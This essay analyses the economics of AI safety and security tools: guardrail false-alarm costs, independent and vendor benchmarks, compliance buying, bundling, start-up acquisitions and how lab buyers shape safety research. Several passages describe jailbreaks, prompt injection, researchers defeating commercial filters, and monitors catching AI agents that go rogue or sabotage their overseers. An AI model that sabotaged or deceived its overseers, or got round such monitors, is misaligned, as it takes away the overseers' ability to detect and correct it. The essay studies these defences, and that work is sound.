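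| Threshold | Attacks missed per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Cost to the company per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% | $20,498 |
| Higher | 25 | 1,000 | 7.0% | $4,500 |

The company saves about $16,000 a day by letting through five times as many attacks. It would prefer the lower threshold only if a missed attack cost it more than about $900. The company's calculation leaves out damage to other people. If each missed attack did $5,000 of harm to strangers, the company would still choose the higher threshold, although the extra 20 attacks would cost those strangers $100,000 a day.

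The 1% in this example is realistic. On one set of harmless requests, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measured false-alarm rates of 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool, 0.6% for Meta's Prompt Guard and 0.1% for Meta's Llama Guard 4. At a million requests a day, those rates would produce roughly 22,000, 6,000 and 1,000 false alarms.

A customer can also see false alarms and delays, because users complain about them, but may never find out about an attack that got through. Vendors therefore compete hardest on the qualities buyers can see. F5's *Evaluating enterprise AI security*, a guide from a company that sells guardrails, advises buyers to set limits on delay and warns that too many false alarms drive employees to AI tools their employer hasn't approved. Some researchers now design filters around fixed limits on delay and false alarms. The filter in *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) takes about 22 milliseconds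 per check and wrongly flagged one of 238 harmless prompts.

All this favours small classifiers that judge one message at a time over slower methods that read a whole conversation, even if the slower methods would catch more subtle misuse.

### What tests of guardrails found

Independent tests could give buyers the information they lack. The ones published since 2025 are useful, but they disagree about which products are good.

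*Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) identified 13 security tools for language models but tested only seven, because owners of proprietary tools didn't take part. It compared them on a set of malicious prompts and rated Lakera Guard and LLM Guard best overall. An older general-purpose model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, raised too many false alarms to be usable.

Two months later, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers wrote or collected 990 requests, from harmless to harmful, and made more than 5,000 disguised versions. They then compared five specialised products with six general-purpose models, which they simply asked whether each request was harmful. All six models scored better overall than any of the products. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless requests, compared with 10.1% for Lakera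 Guard and 18.9% for NVIDIA's NeMo, the two best products. Several products recognised the typical patterns of known attacks but were poor at judging whether a request was harmful.

LLM Guard, a joint winner in the first test, came ninth out of 11 in the second. In *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, LLM Guard passed every prompt as harmless, while NeMo flagged every prompt as malicious. The testers probably used different settings, and NeMo's performance depends on the language model that the customer connects to it. But a buyer who read only one of these tests would have had a confident and possibly wrong idea of which tool to choose.

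The broadest test so far is *BELLS-O*, by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a guardrail vendor. It measured detection, false alarms, delay and cost together for 33 systems from 17 developers. For ordinary content moderation, the best specialised filters and the best general models both caught 93–96% of harmful material, and the specialised filters were typically about five times faster. So the market's preference for small, fast classifiers does little harm here.

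Waibl and colleagues found that the specialised products did much worse on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safety training. Their tests included harmless requests written in the style of an attack, and the median specialised system flagged 50.4% of these, compared with 14.2% for the median general model. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. Its false-alarm rate should be far lower in normal use, because ordinary users rarely write like attackers. The ranking changed again for prompt injection, where a dedicated detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks with 0.3% false alarms and no general model caught more than 69.2%.

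When Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related general models, the newer or larger one raised fewer false alarms in five pairs, and in three of those it also caught fewer attacks. Those three pairs fit the trade-off predicted by the cost example. However, developers build these models mainly for other work, so pressure from guardrail customers may have had nothing to do with it.

Even a careful test leaves a buyer uncertain about the most important number, the false-alarm rate. The leading filter for moderating requests flagged none of the 300 harmless ones in *BELLS-O*, but with a sample that small, its true rate could still be as high as 1%. The company in the example could therefore get anywhere from no false alarms to 10,000 a day. Testers would need many thousands of harmless requests, preferably from the buyer's own traffic, to narrow that range.

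The source of the test material can also distort the results. A small model from the French company Mistral initially scored about 97%, suspiciously far ahead of the others. The researchers realised that another Mistral model had written part of the test. After they had a different model paraphrase those items, the score fell to 94%.

Vendors also publish tests, some of which include their own products. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of the vendor Enkrypt AI, compares the company's guardrail with several competitors'. Its general finding, that stronger security often makes a product less usable, fits the independent results, but a buyer has reason to distrust a vendor's ranking of its own product against competitors'. Waibl and colleagues make the same complaint about another index, in which the publisher's own products lead most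 categories.

These fixed sets of prompts don't measure how well a guardrail works against an attacker who studies it and keeps trying. Vissers's *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails* describes a joint study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich defeated several commercial filters. Vissers's firm, Blue41, has an interest in that conclusion, but some of the researchers work for companies that rely on such filters.

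### Antivirus tests

Buyers of computer security software have had the same problem for decades, and independent testing labs have been one response. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian lab, has tested security software publicly since 2004. Its main business tests, such as *Business Security Test March-June 2026* (2026), measure how well the software protects against threats and how much it slows a computer down.

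Tests can reveal large differences that buyers would otherwise miss. In March 2026, SecureIQLab (2026), an American lab, ran more than 4,500 attacks against 12 cloud firewalls, which filter traffic to and from a company's rented servers. Their security scores ranged from 36.3% to 98.5%, a very wide range for a mature kind of product. Palo Alto Networks, the winner, advertises its score (as 99.07%) and its lead of nearly 20 points in *SECUREIQLAB REPORT*. A test can therefore fix a lemons market by giving a good vendor something to show customers.

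But vendors can refuse to take part. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs a well-known test in which its staff imitate real hacking groups. The number of participants fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, said the team makes the test harder every year to push the industry forward, and conceded that it may have gone too far.

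If buyers assumed that a vendor stays out of a test because its product is bad, refusing would hurt its sales and nearly every vendor would take part. The three companies evidently thought refusing would do them little harm. Palo Alto Networks has since joined a new test by the British firm SE Labs, with results due in January 2027, and is advertising its win at SecureIQLab. A vendor with several tests to choose from can publicise only the results it likes, and a tester who makes the test too hard may lose the companies that buyers most want to compare.

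Such tests reward techniques that stop known attacks without slowing the customer down or interrupting legitimate work. NSS Labs' *When Firewalls Fail Gracefully* even replaced a measure of price with one of false-alarm accuracy. The tests give less credit for protection against new attacks, because a lab needs an example of an attack before it can include it in a test.

Tests of AI guardrails are starting to follow this model. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a plan to test them under a standard from the antivirus industry's testing organisation. It has 24 attack scenarios and another eight that check for false alarms, such as whether a filter blocks staff training material about prompt injection. Vendors can dispute preliminary results. But as of November 2026, Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026) still marked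 its own lab tests of products from Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare as "pending".

### Compliance lists and bundles

Some customers buy security products mainly to show that they have them. Anderson observed that managers often buy a product they know is inferior because it comes from a famous supplier and nobody will fire them for choosing it if something goes wrong. Company lawyers praise this as "due diligence". Anderson also thought that vendors were keenest on official certificates for products that customers bought for this reason, such as firewalls. Under the European scheme, the vendor paid for the evaluation and could look for the most lenient evaluator. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases, and the evaluation was unsatisfactory in all of them. Because these were all disputes and come from one expert's experience, they are weak evidence of how often certificates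 are misleading in general.

A customer that only needs to satisfy a list of requirements will choose the cheapest product that meets them. If a $20,000 filter and a $60,000 filter both count as "input screening", this customer has no reason to pay more for the second filter's better detection. Vendors do better by adding features that an auditor can check on paper, such as logs, access controls and reports that match a published framework.

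SecureIQLab's plan rewards these features too. A tool earns full marks for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without a log, and 25% for logging an attack that it fails to stop. The lab scores compliance reports separately, and it reminded customers of the August 2026 deadline under the EU's AI Act. Logs are useful because investigators need them after an incident. A compliance list can also make companies buy tools that protect other people, which they would never have bought otherwise. But this only helps the techniques on the list, and regulators can more easily list a technique that several vendors already sell.

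Bundling, in which a large supplier includes a small product with something the customer already buys, can keep even customers who care about quality from buying the better product. Anderson explains the underlying economics: software costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero and often leaves one dominant firm. The leak filter described earlier costs $50,000 a year and saves its buyer $200,000. If the buyer's cloud provider includes, at no extra charge, a weaker filter that saves $160,000, the better filter adds only $40,000 in savings for $50,000, so the buyer does without it. The better filter's vendor can charge even less if the buyer can't tell that it is better.

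Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare offer guardrails as part of larger cloud services, according to Agent Security Index, and F5 now sells one formerly owned by the start-up CalypsoAI. Bundled guardrails aren't necessarily worse. In Wavestone's test, all three guardrails from cloud providers scored above 80%, far ahead of the tools that flagged everything or nothing.

Bundling favors filters for problems that nearly all of a platform's customers share, such as hate speech and leaked card numbers. A detector for a danger that concerns only a few laboratories adds little to a bundle. But a cloud provider that hosts open models could include probes, which an outside vendor couldn't.

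### How far the comparison holds

AI safety tools are most like security products when a system's owner buys a filter to stop outside attackers. Buyers find the quality of these filters as hard to judge as security buyers did when Anderson wrote, and attackers adapt to whatever defence they meet.

Anderson illustrates the attacker's advantage with a program that has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the attacker's bug is probably not among them. (Anderson's figures are 100,000 bugs and 10%, but finding that many would take ten times as much testing.) A guardrail's developers face a similar problem, because users can phrase a request in far more ways than any test can include.

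The comparison with computer security is weaker when the model may be the source of the harm. A firewall's maker doesn't normally have to worry that the server behind it is trying to deceive its owner. Antivirus-style tests of guardrails provide almost no information about this danger, and Waibl and colleagues left loss of control out of *BELLS-O* because they considered it inapplicable to the kind of filter they were testing.

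*StepShield* (2026) tests monitors that watch for misbehaving AI agents. An agent went rogue in 8.1% of the test cases. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of these and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the rest, so about 60% of its alarms were real. A monitor based on fixed patterns caught 86% but flagged 78% of harmless behaviour, so only 9% of its alarms were real. These shares also depend on the base rate. If only 100 in a million actions were bad, 0.17% of the language model's alarms would be real.

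But a monitor with many false alarms can still be worth having for a lab that suspects its own model. All copies of a model have the same weights, so one confirmed case of an agent sabotaging its overseers is evidence about every copy. Suppose the 10,094 alarms in the earlier example came from a lab's own agents. Staff checking them in random order would, on average, find the first real one after about 105. A shop wouldn't tolerate that ratio in a customer-service chatbot, but a lab could reasonably pay people to read a hundred transcripts to learn that its model is dangerous. The lab can also rerun the model in the same situation and inspect its activations, which antivirus companies can't do to the criminals who write malware. Vendors in the security market have therefore had little practice building the monitors that such a lab would want.

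Another difference is that the company that trains a model can sometimes remove a fault for everyone at once. Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answered requests that they classified as harmful when asked separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of such requests, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Those models could already identify much of what a guardrail would flag, and their developers could have trained them to act on those classifications or had them check each request first. Anderson mentions a similar possibility for ordinary software, where a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) might eliminate a large class of bugs.

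Some weaknesses can't be fixed this way. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* explains that programmers can prevent SQL injection, an old attack on databases, by writing code properly, but that prompt injection exploits language models' basic tendency to confuse instructions with other text. Companies have to keep managing the risk of prompt injection, so some demand for outside tools should last.

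A developer that can fix a fault may have reasons not to. Anderson argues that Microsoft shipped early versions of Windows with little security because strict controls would have made work harder for the programmers whose applications attracted customers. Releasing a product quickly and fixing it later was rational because the first successful platform could dominate the market. Frontier labs have some of the same incentives, since they also compete for programmers and release models quickly. Start-ups can sell guardrails while the labs leave faults in place, but the start-ups risk losing much of that business whenever a lab fixes its model or a cloud provider adds a free filter.

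## How the prospect of being bought steers research

A start-up whose product may soon come free with a larger company's software has good reason to sell itself while the product is still worth something. Its investors also need a way to cash out. Most start-ups can't list on a stock exchange, because public investors usually expect large and predictable revenue. A sale requires only one buyer, who may care more about the team or the technology than about revenue. Most venture-backed start-ups that don't fail are therefore eventually sold.

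Startups in this market can be sold early. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI systems, and Haize Labs, which sold red teaming and guardrails, both started in 2024 and found buyers in 2026, when Promptfoo had 23 employees. *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, by the research firm Forrester, suggests that founders don't wait because customers' security budgets are under pressure and a young company can't easily meet every country's rules about where software and staff must be. A founder who expects to sell within two or three years has to think about likely buyers when choosing what to build.

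### A filter or an audit

Suppose a founder could develop either a runtime filter that blocks harmful actions by AI agents or an auditing method that searches a model's internals for signs that it is deceiving its developer. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the founder sees a 40% chance of selling the filter company for $250 million and a 5% chance of selling the auditing company for $1 billion. Either company is worth nothing if it isn't sold.

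Suppose a founder can start either a filter company with a 40% chance of selling for $250 million or an auditing company with a 5% chance of selling for $1 billion. The filter company is worth $100 million on average and the auditing company $50 million, so the founder builds the filter, although a successful auditing company would sell for four times as much.

The number of possible buyers could explain the entire difference in the chances. If ten security vendors each have an independent 5% chance of making an offer, the chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If only one frontier lab could use the auditing method, and it is as likely to make an offer as each vendor, the chance is 5%. With four such labs, it would be 18.5%, and the auditing company would be worth $185 million.

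Masclans finds that start-ups based on scientific research have up to 40% fewer possible buyers, and that those buyers are 53% larger on average. When there are few buyers, they can keep most of the gains from an invention. A start-up is at less of a disadvantage if it can grow by selling its own product, but that is hard when its method has only a handful of customers.

A venture fund would make the same choice as the founder. If it pays $10 million for 15% of either company, its average return is $15 million from the filter and $7.5 million from the audit, so it expects to lose money on the audit. Even a fund that backed 20 auditing companies would have a 36% chance of none of them being sold, while a fund that backed 20 filter companies would almost certainly see several sold.

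These results depend heavily on the price a lab would pay. OpenAI reportedly explored buying the interpretability company Goodfire for at least $5 billion, and a 5% chance of selling at $5 billion has an expected value of $250 million. One completed deal of that size could change many founders' calculations.

A founder who has chosen a product can also shape it to suit a company that might acquire the start-up. Dreadnode, a start-up that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, ranks its findings by severity and matches them to widely used security standards (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing*). That makes the findings easy to add to a larger security product. But ordinary customers want these features too, so the features don't prove that Dreadnode's founders had an acquirer in mind. Security vendors and start-ups sell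 to the same businesses, so a start-up that pleases those businesses also becomes attractive to the vendors. The prospect of being acquired probably matters most for techniques that a few customers would value but that don't fit any vendor's product.

### Starting a company in order to sell it

Economists have studied the effects of a possible buyout since 1988, when Rasmusen's *Entry for Buyout* showed that the prospect of being bought can make it profitable for a new company to enter a market where it would otherwise lose money.

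Suppose a company has a market to itself and earns $90 million from it. If a start-up enters with an equivalent product, competition leaves each with $40 million. The established company would lose $50 million, so it would pay up to that much to buy the start-up, whose owners would accept anything above $40 million. If the product costs $45 million to develop, a founder would develop it only if they expected to sell the start-up for more than that, say for $48 million.

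In this example, the founder makes money by threatening the buyer's profits, a tactic Rasmusen compares to blackmail. Rasmusen also finds that it can fail when there are several established companies or several potential entrants. AI security has plenty of both, so this kind of threat probably explains few of its acquisitions. Forrester reports that vendors bought companies for other reasons, to gain products, experts and early customers they lacked and to avoid being the only large vendor without an AI security product.

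A company that buys a competing product may have no reason to finish it. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) is named for purchases that a company makes solely to shut down a future competitor. It gives the example of Questcor, which had a US monopoly on a type of hormone drug. In 2013 Questcor bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor and then didn't develop it.

To find out how common such purchases are, Cunningham and colleagues followed more than 16,000 drug projects from more than 4,000 companies. They counted a project as overlapping if it was for the same type of treatment and worked by the same mechanism as one of the buyer's drugs. After a purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue than projects whose buyers had no such drug. Before the purchase, the two groups had developed at about the same rate.

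The drop was concentrated among buyers with few competitors or many years left on a patent, which had the most to lose from a new rival. Overlapping purchases also clustered just below the price at which companies had to notify the American competition authorities. Cunningham and colleagues checked whether buyers were after the staff, but only 22% of the inventors went on to work for the buyer. They conservatively estimate that 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions were killer acquisitions.

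That is a small share, though those drugs might have mattered a lot to patients. The overall effect on society is still unclear, because the hope of selling to a worried competitor also leads people to fund drug projects that nobody would otherwise start.

The same thing could happen to a safety tool that overlaps with its buyer's products. For example, the security company CrowdStrike bought a company with a filter for AI systems in 2025 and agreed to buy another in 2026. It may well merge the two filters or drop one. Dropping one would matter little if the remaining filter were as good, but more if the dropped filter used a method that nobody else was developing.

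### Where the models disagree

*Killer Acquisitions and Beyond* (Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel, 2024) examines whether start-ups would try a wider or narrower range of ideas if they couldn't sell themselves to established companies. It starts with a simple model in which an established company and a start-up decide only how much to spend on research. If the law bans acquisitions, the chance that at least one of the two companies succeeds is 11.8%. If the law allows them, the chance is 14.6% when the start-up gets all the gains from a sale, but 11.6% when the buyer does. A ban can therefore slightly increase innovation, because a company that can't buy its rival spends more trying to invent the product first.

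The full model also lets companies choose among many approaches to a problem, only one of which will work. Here a ban never raises the chance of success and sometimes lowers it. The established company spends more, but only on approaches the start-up is already trying.

A simplified example using the earlier figures shows how a ban on acquisitions can reduce variety. Suppose there are 100 approaches, each equally likely to be the one that works. The first costs $10,000 to try, the second $20,000, and so on. If the start-up finds the one that works, it would earn $40 million by competing or $48 million by selling itself. Each approach has a 1% chance of working, so it is worth trying if it costs at most $400,000 under a ban or $480,000 without one. The start-up will therefore try up to 40 approaches under a ban and up to 48 without one. This holds even if the buyer intends to shelve the result,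 because the start-up gets paid either way.

In other cases, a ban on acquisitions makes no difference to the variety of approaches tried. If the established company would put the invention on the market itself, it may already have enough reason to try the most expensive approaches. Letina and colleagues conclude that a ban is then clearly good, since it preserves competition without reducing innovation. They also find that governments could encourage innovation by making stock listings more profitable for start-ups, while higher taxes on acquisitions would probably discourage it.

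Matouschek and Callander (2021), in *The Novelty of Innovation*, reach a less favourable conclusion about acquisitions. In their model, a start-up chooses how different its technology will be from what already exists. It chooses something more novel than an established company would if it has to compete, but something less novel if it can sell itself, to maximise its value to the buyer. They therefore see a case for strict competition policy that pushes start-ups to be bold.

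These models can both be right because they measure different kinds of variety. Letina and colleagues count the approaches to a given goal, such as different ways to improve a runtime filter. Matouschek and Callander consider how far a start-up moves away from existing technology, for example by developing a deep auditing method instead of a filter. The prospect of a sale could lead more people to try more filter designs while leaving fewer people to work on audits. Whether that would be good for AI safety depends on whether the field mainly needs better versions of existing tools or new kinds of tools.

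Economists also disagree about whether start-ups move towards products that compete with a buyer's or complement them. In Rasmusen's model, the start-up profits by being a threat. Warg argues that start-ups expecting to be bought will make their inventions better complement what established companies already own. In Bryan and Hovenkamp's *Antitrust Limits on Startup Acquisitions*, start-ups favour inventions that improve the market leader's technology over ones that would help a weaker company catch up. Which applies depends on what the buyer is paying for. Most security vendors had little AI security of their own when they began buying, so Warg's account seems to fit them better than Rasmusen's.

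Some direct evidence suggests that founders adapt to buyers. *Catering Innovation*, a 2018 paper by Wang, compares entrepreneurs' patents with those of the companies that might buy them. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the patents overlap more in markets closer to monopoly. The review adds that designing a niche technology for an industry giant probably leads to fewer breakthroughs, which is plausible but harder to measure than patent overlap.

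### The deals of 2024 to 2026

The table lists 15 sales of companies that make AI safety tools, by month of announcement. The prices for 2024 and 2025 come from Forrester, and several are approximate. Prices in this market are often hard to confirm. For instance, Orrick, the law firm that advised Protect AI, announced the sale without a price in *AI Security Pioneer Protect AI To Be Acquired by Palo Alto Networks* (2025). CrowdStrike didn't disclose the prices of Fiddler and Dreadnode, and Otto takes those figures from the *Wall Street Journal*.

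| Date | Company | Buyer | Price | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Robust Intelligence | Cisco | About $500 million (estimate) | Testing of AI models |
| April 2025 | Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | $650 million | Security for AI models and applications |
| May 2025 | Apex Security | Tenable | About $105 million | Tracking of risks from companies' use of AI |
| June 2025 | Invariant Labs | Snyk | Undisclosed | Guardrails and monitoring for agents |
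| August 2025 | Prompt Security | SentinelOne | About $250 million | Monitoring of AI use |
| September 2025 | Aim Security | Cato Networks | $300–350 million | Control of AI use |
| September 2025 | CalypsoAI | F5 | $180 million | Guardrails |
| September 2025 | Lakera | Check Point | About $300 million | Guardrails |
| September 2025 | Pangea | CrowdStrike | $260 million | Guardrails and monitoring |
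| November 2025 | SPLX | Zscaler | Undisclosed | Red teaming |
| March 2026 | Promptfoo | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Evaluation and red teaming |
| August 2026 | Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | Undisclosed | Guardrails and compliance |
| September 2026 | Haize Labs | Beacon | Undisclosed | Red teaming, guardrails and monitoring |
| November 2026 | Fiddler | CrowdStrike | $400 million (press report) | Monitoring and guardrails |
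| November 2026 | Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | $95 million (press report) | Red teaming |

Security vendors were the buyers in 12 of the 15 deals, counting Cisco and F5, which sell both networking and security products. The other three buyers were OpenAI, Beacon and Anaconda, a supplier of software for data scientists. Anaconda wanted Enkrypt's security and compliance features for its development platform, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

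Most of these products filter or monitor AI systems in use, and most of the others look for weaknesses before release. Fiddler's software goes somewhat further than filtering, because it lets developers trace an agent's reasoning to find the step that went wrong (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). But it also blocks bad inputs and outputs in less than 80 milliseconds, a feature of the kind security customers already pay for. None of the 15 companies mainly sold a way to read a model's internal activations, and none specialised in detecting models that deceive their developers.

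Founders may have chosen filters because they hoped to sell to a security vendor, or they may have been thinking only of customers. The table can't show which, because vendors can buy only companies that already exist. But later founders can see from the deals what sells. The eight prices that Forrester lists total more than $2.5 billion, about two and a half times the venture money that New Market Pitch counted going into AI safety companies in 2024 and 2025.

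Frontier labs have begun to buy security companies too. In October 2026 Anthropic bought Opaque Systems, whose technology lets AI systems use sensitive data while hardware keeps it protected (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). Opaque isn't in the table because it protects data rather than testing or monitoring AI. If labs keep buying security companies, founders will have a reason to consider what labs need, but a security vendor is still a much more likely buyer.

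### Promptfoo after the sale

Promptfoo lets developers run the same tests and attacks on models from many companies. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it by the time of the sale and that 130,000 were using it each month. The core software is open source, so anyone can read, copy and change it.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* notes that Promptfoo had raised more than $23 million and that investors had reportedly valued it at $86 million in July 2025. On March 9, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and promised to keep developing the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would continue to support models from many providers.

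Promptfoo seems to have kept that promise so far. The review site AppSec Santa lists recent versions that add support for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and new functions for models on Amazon's cloud. It counts 394 contributors to the project, up from the 248 that the AI company TinyFish counted when it wrote about the sale. Unless the two used different methods, outside developers have continued to join. Promptfoo has always published mainly code, so this activity is the best available sign that its public work has continued.

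Supporting competitors' models is fairly easy, however, because each new model mostly needs a small piece of code that outside contributors can write. OpenAI would have more reason to neglect features that make its own models look bad or that help companies switch to a competitor. TinyFish's *OpenAI Buys Promptfoo* argues that Promptfoo was valuable because it was neutral, and that OpenAI hasn't announced any separation between the open-source project and its own product. It also points out that Promptfoo uses OpenAI's GPT-5 by default to judge whether an attack succeeded. Promptfoo made that choice before the sale, but OpenAI now owns both the test and its default judge.

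The open-source licence limits how much damage OpenAI could do. If OpenAI abandoned the project or degraded support for other models, developers could copy the code and keep developing it without OpenAI. They would still have to replace the paid staff who maintain the project and persuade large companies to trust the new version.

### Haize Labs after the sale

Haize Labs changed direction far more. It had worked on red teaming and safeguards with frontier labs and sold a testing and monitoring platform to large enterprises. On September 17, 2026, it announced its sale to Beacon, a Toronto company that owns 45 software businesses. According to Dina (2026), in *'No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500'*, those businesses serve more than 22,000 organisations, "from campgrounds to construction companies".

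Haize's team is now Beacon's applied research group. Haize's chief executive, Leonard Tang, runs the AI system that Beacon installs across its companies, and the group's first priority is AI infrastructure those companies can share. Tang says big corporations will have plenty of AI and the harder problem is making it useful for the rest of the economy.

The move could help Beacon's customers a lot, since they would be unlikely to hire their own red team. But a campground's booking agent mostly needs protection from ordinary errors and misuse. People who had been looking for weaknesses in frontier models now work full-time elsewhere, so the labs must find that expertise in-house or from another supplier.

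The sale is less than three months old, so it is too early to say whether the team will keep publishing research or maintaining its open-source code. Beacon has much less to gain from either than a company that needs to impress frontier labs. Support for models from different developers seems more likely to continue, because Beacon doesn't sell a frontier model and can use whichever works best for each of its companies.

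Beacon's acquisition of Haize would have been hard to predict from economic theory. The two companies didn't compete, so Beacon wasn't eliminating a rival, and Haize's work for frontier labs wasn't an obvious fit for campground software. A founder can plan for a likely buyer and still end up with a different one, and the team then works on what that buyer needs.

### Lakera after the sale

Check Point, an Israeli security vendor best known for firewalls, bought the guardrail company Lakera to add runtime protection for language models and agents to its products.

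Lakera continued some of its public research, at least at first. In October 2025, a month after Check Point announced the deal, researchers from Lakera and UK AISI released b3, an open benchmark that compares how well more than 30 language models resist attacks when they run AI agents. They must have done most of the work before the sale, so b3 is weak evidence of what Lakera's researchers will publish in later years, but the new owner didn't stop them from releasing nearly finished work.

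Outside researchers have also continued to study Lakera's product, for example in the *BELLS-O* comparison. Lakera Guard can work with models from any developer, and its owner, Check Point, has no frontier model of its own to favour. In this respect, a security vendor is a safer owner for such a tool than a lab.

The greater risk at a company like Check Point is that research gradually slows. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Slack Acquisitions* describes deals in which the buyer absorbs a start-up's technology and, without intending to destroy it, never develops it fully. For example, an acquired start-up's researchers may spend their time connecting their filter to the buyer's firewall. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from normal product development.

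### What a sale can make possible

A buyer's large customer base can outweigh a loss of quality. The leak filter described earlier saves its 2,000 customers $200,000 each, or $400 million in total, every year. Suppose a security vendor buys it and includes a simpler version in its own product. This version saves each customer half as much, $100,000, but 10,000 companies switch it on, so the total saving rises to $1 billion a year. Most of those companies might never have heard of the original start-up, let alone tested and bought its product.

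Knowledge can also spread after a sale. *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025) examines more than 1,000 purchases by eight large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Patents that changed hands received significantly more citations afterwards than comparable patents, and the buyers' own citations account for only part of the increase. This finding balances that of the drug study, which Ederer also worked on.

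More than half of the start-ups' employees left the buyers within three years. The increase in citations was larger where fewer employees stayed, perhaps because those who left took their knowledge to other companies. If AI safety works the same way, a buyer that abandons a technique may not be able to keep it from spreading. However, most of the start-ups in the study had no patents, so its results on citations may not apply to safety companies, whose value lies mainly in their software, data and staff.

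Investors who hope a company will be bought also fund work that would otherwise have no funding. Promptfoo raised more than $23 million from investors, and 350,000 developers had used its tool, many without paying. A foundation might have funded a free testing tool, but probably not a sales team and support for hundreds of large companies.

Investors have continued to fund AI security companies since the wave of sales in 2025. In September 2026, HiddenLayer raised $100 million to expand its runtime security (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). The same day, AIR Security announced $50 million for a firewall for AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). Rising demand for protection may explain these investments as well as the earlier sales do. Either way, the $150 million went to products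 that resemble the ones security vendors had been buying. A founder with a deep auditing method would need an investor who believes a lab will one day pay far more for it, or a donor who doesn't need a sale.

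## When a few frontier labs are the main customers

A frontier lab could badly want a deep auditing method and still pay little for it, because the price depends on what each side can do without a deal. A start-up whose product only labs can use has few other buyers, while each lab employs researchers who might be able to build something similar.

### Monopsony and hold-up

A monopsonist, the only buyer in a market, can profit by turning down some work that is worth more than the seller needs to be paid, because buying less keeps the price down. Suppose two red teams can work only for one lab, and each would do work worth $25 million to it. One team would accept $10 million and the other needs $20 million, but the lab has to pay both the same rate. Hiring both would cost $40 million for work worth $50 million, a gain of $10 million. Hiring only the cheaper team would gain the lab $15 million,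 so it turns the other team away, even though that team's work is worth $5 million more than the $20 million it needs.

Hold-up can happen even in a market with several buyers. It occurs when a seller invests in a product before agreeing on a price, and the buyer then presses for a price too low to cover the investment. The money is already spent, or "sunk", so the seller is better off accepting any payment than getting nothing, and sellers who expect this don't invest.

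Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978) that when an investment is worth much more to one customer than to anyone else, the supplier and that customer will tend to merge, because under one owner they no longer have to bargain with each other.

### A bargaining example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a start-up can develop an auditing tool for $40 million, and that the tool would be worth $100 million to a lab. Once the tool exists, the lab's own researchers could copy it for $30 million, because the start-up has already found out which ideas work. Supplying the finished tool would cost the start-up almost nothing.

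Buying the tool instead of copying it saves the lab $30 million. If the two sides split that saving evenly, the lab pays $15 million and the start-up loses $25 million on the project, so the founders never develop the tool. The tool's value to the lab doesn't change this result, because the lab would pay the same $15 million for a tool worth $1 billion if it could still copy it for $30 million.

The lab loses too, because it would have come out $55 million ahead if it had promised $45 million in advance. But to sign an advance contract, the lab and the start-up have to specify what the start-up will deliver, which is hard for research that hasn't happened yet.

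If five labs each pay $15 million, the start-up earns $75 million and makes a profit of $35 million. It needs at least three labs to cover its costs.

| Buyers | Cost of copying | Price per buyer | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $30 million | $15 million | $15 million | –$25 million |
| Two | $30 million | $15 million | $30 million | –$10 million |
| Three | $30 million | $15 million | $45 million | $5 million |
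| Five | $30 million | $15 million | $75 million | $35 million |
| Five | $10 million | $5 million | $25 million | –$15 million |
| One | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | $10 million |

Suppose one of the five labs demands exclusivity. The start-up would lose $60 million from the other four, so it needs at least $75 million from this one. The lab will agree only if keeping the tool from its competitors is worth an extra $60 million to it. Exclusive sale alone may not be worth that, since the other four labs could still copy the tool for $30 million each, so the lab would also want the start-up to keep the method secret. An exclusivity deal can therefore stop the start-up from publishing a safety technique as well as from selling it to other labs.

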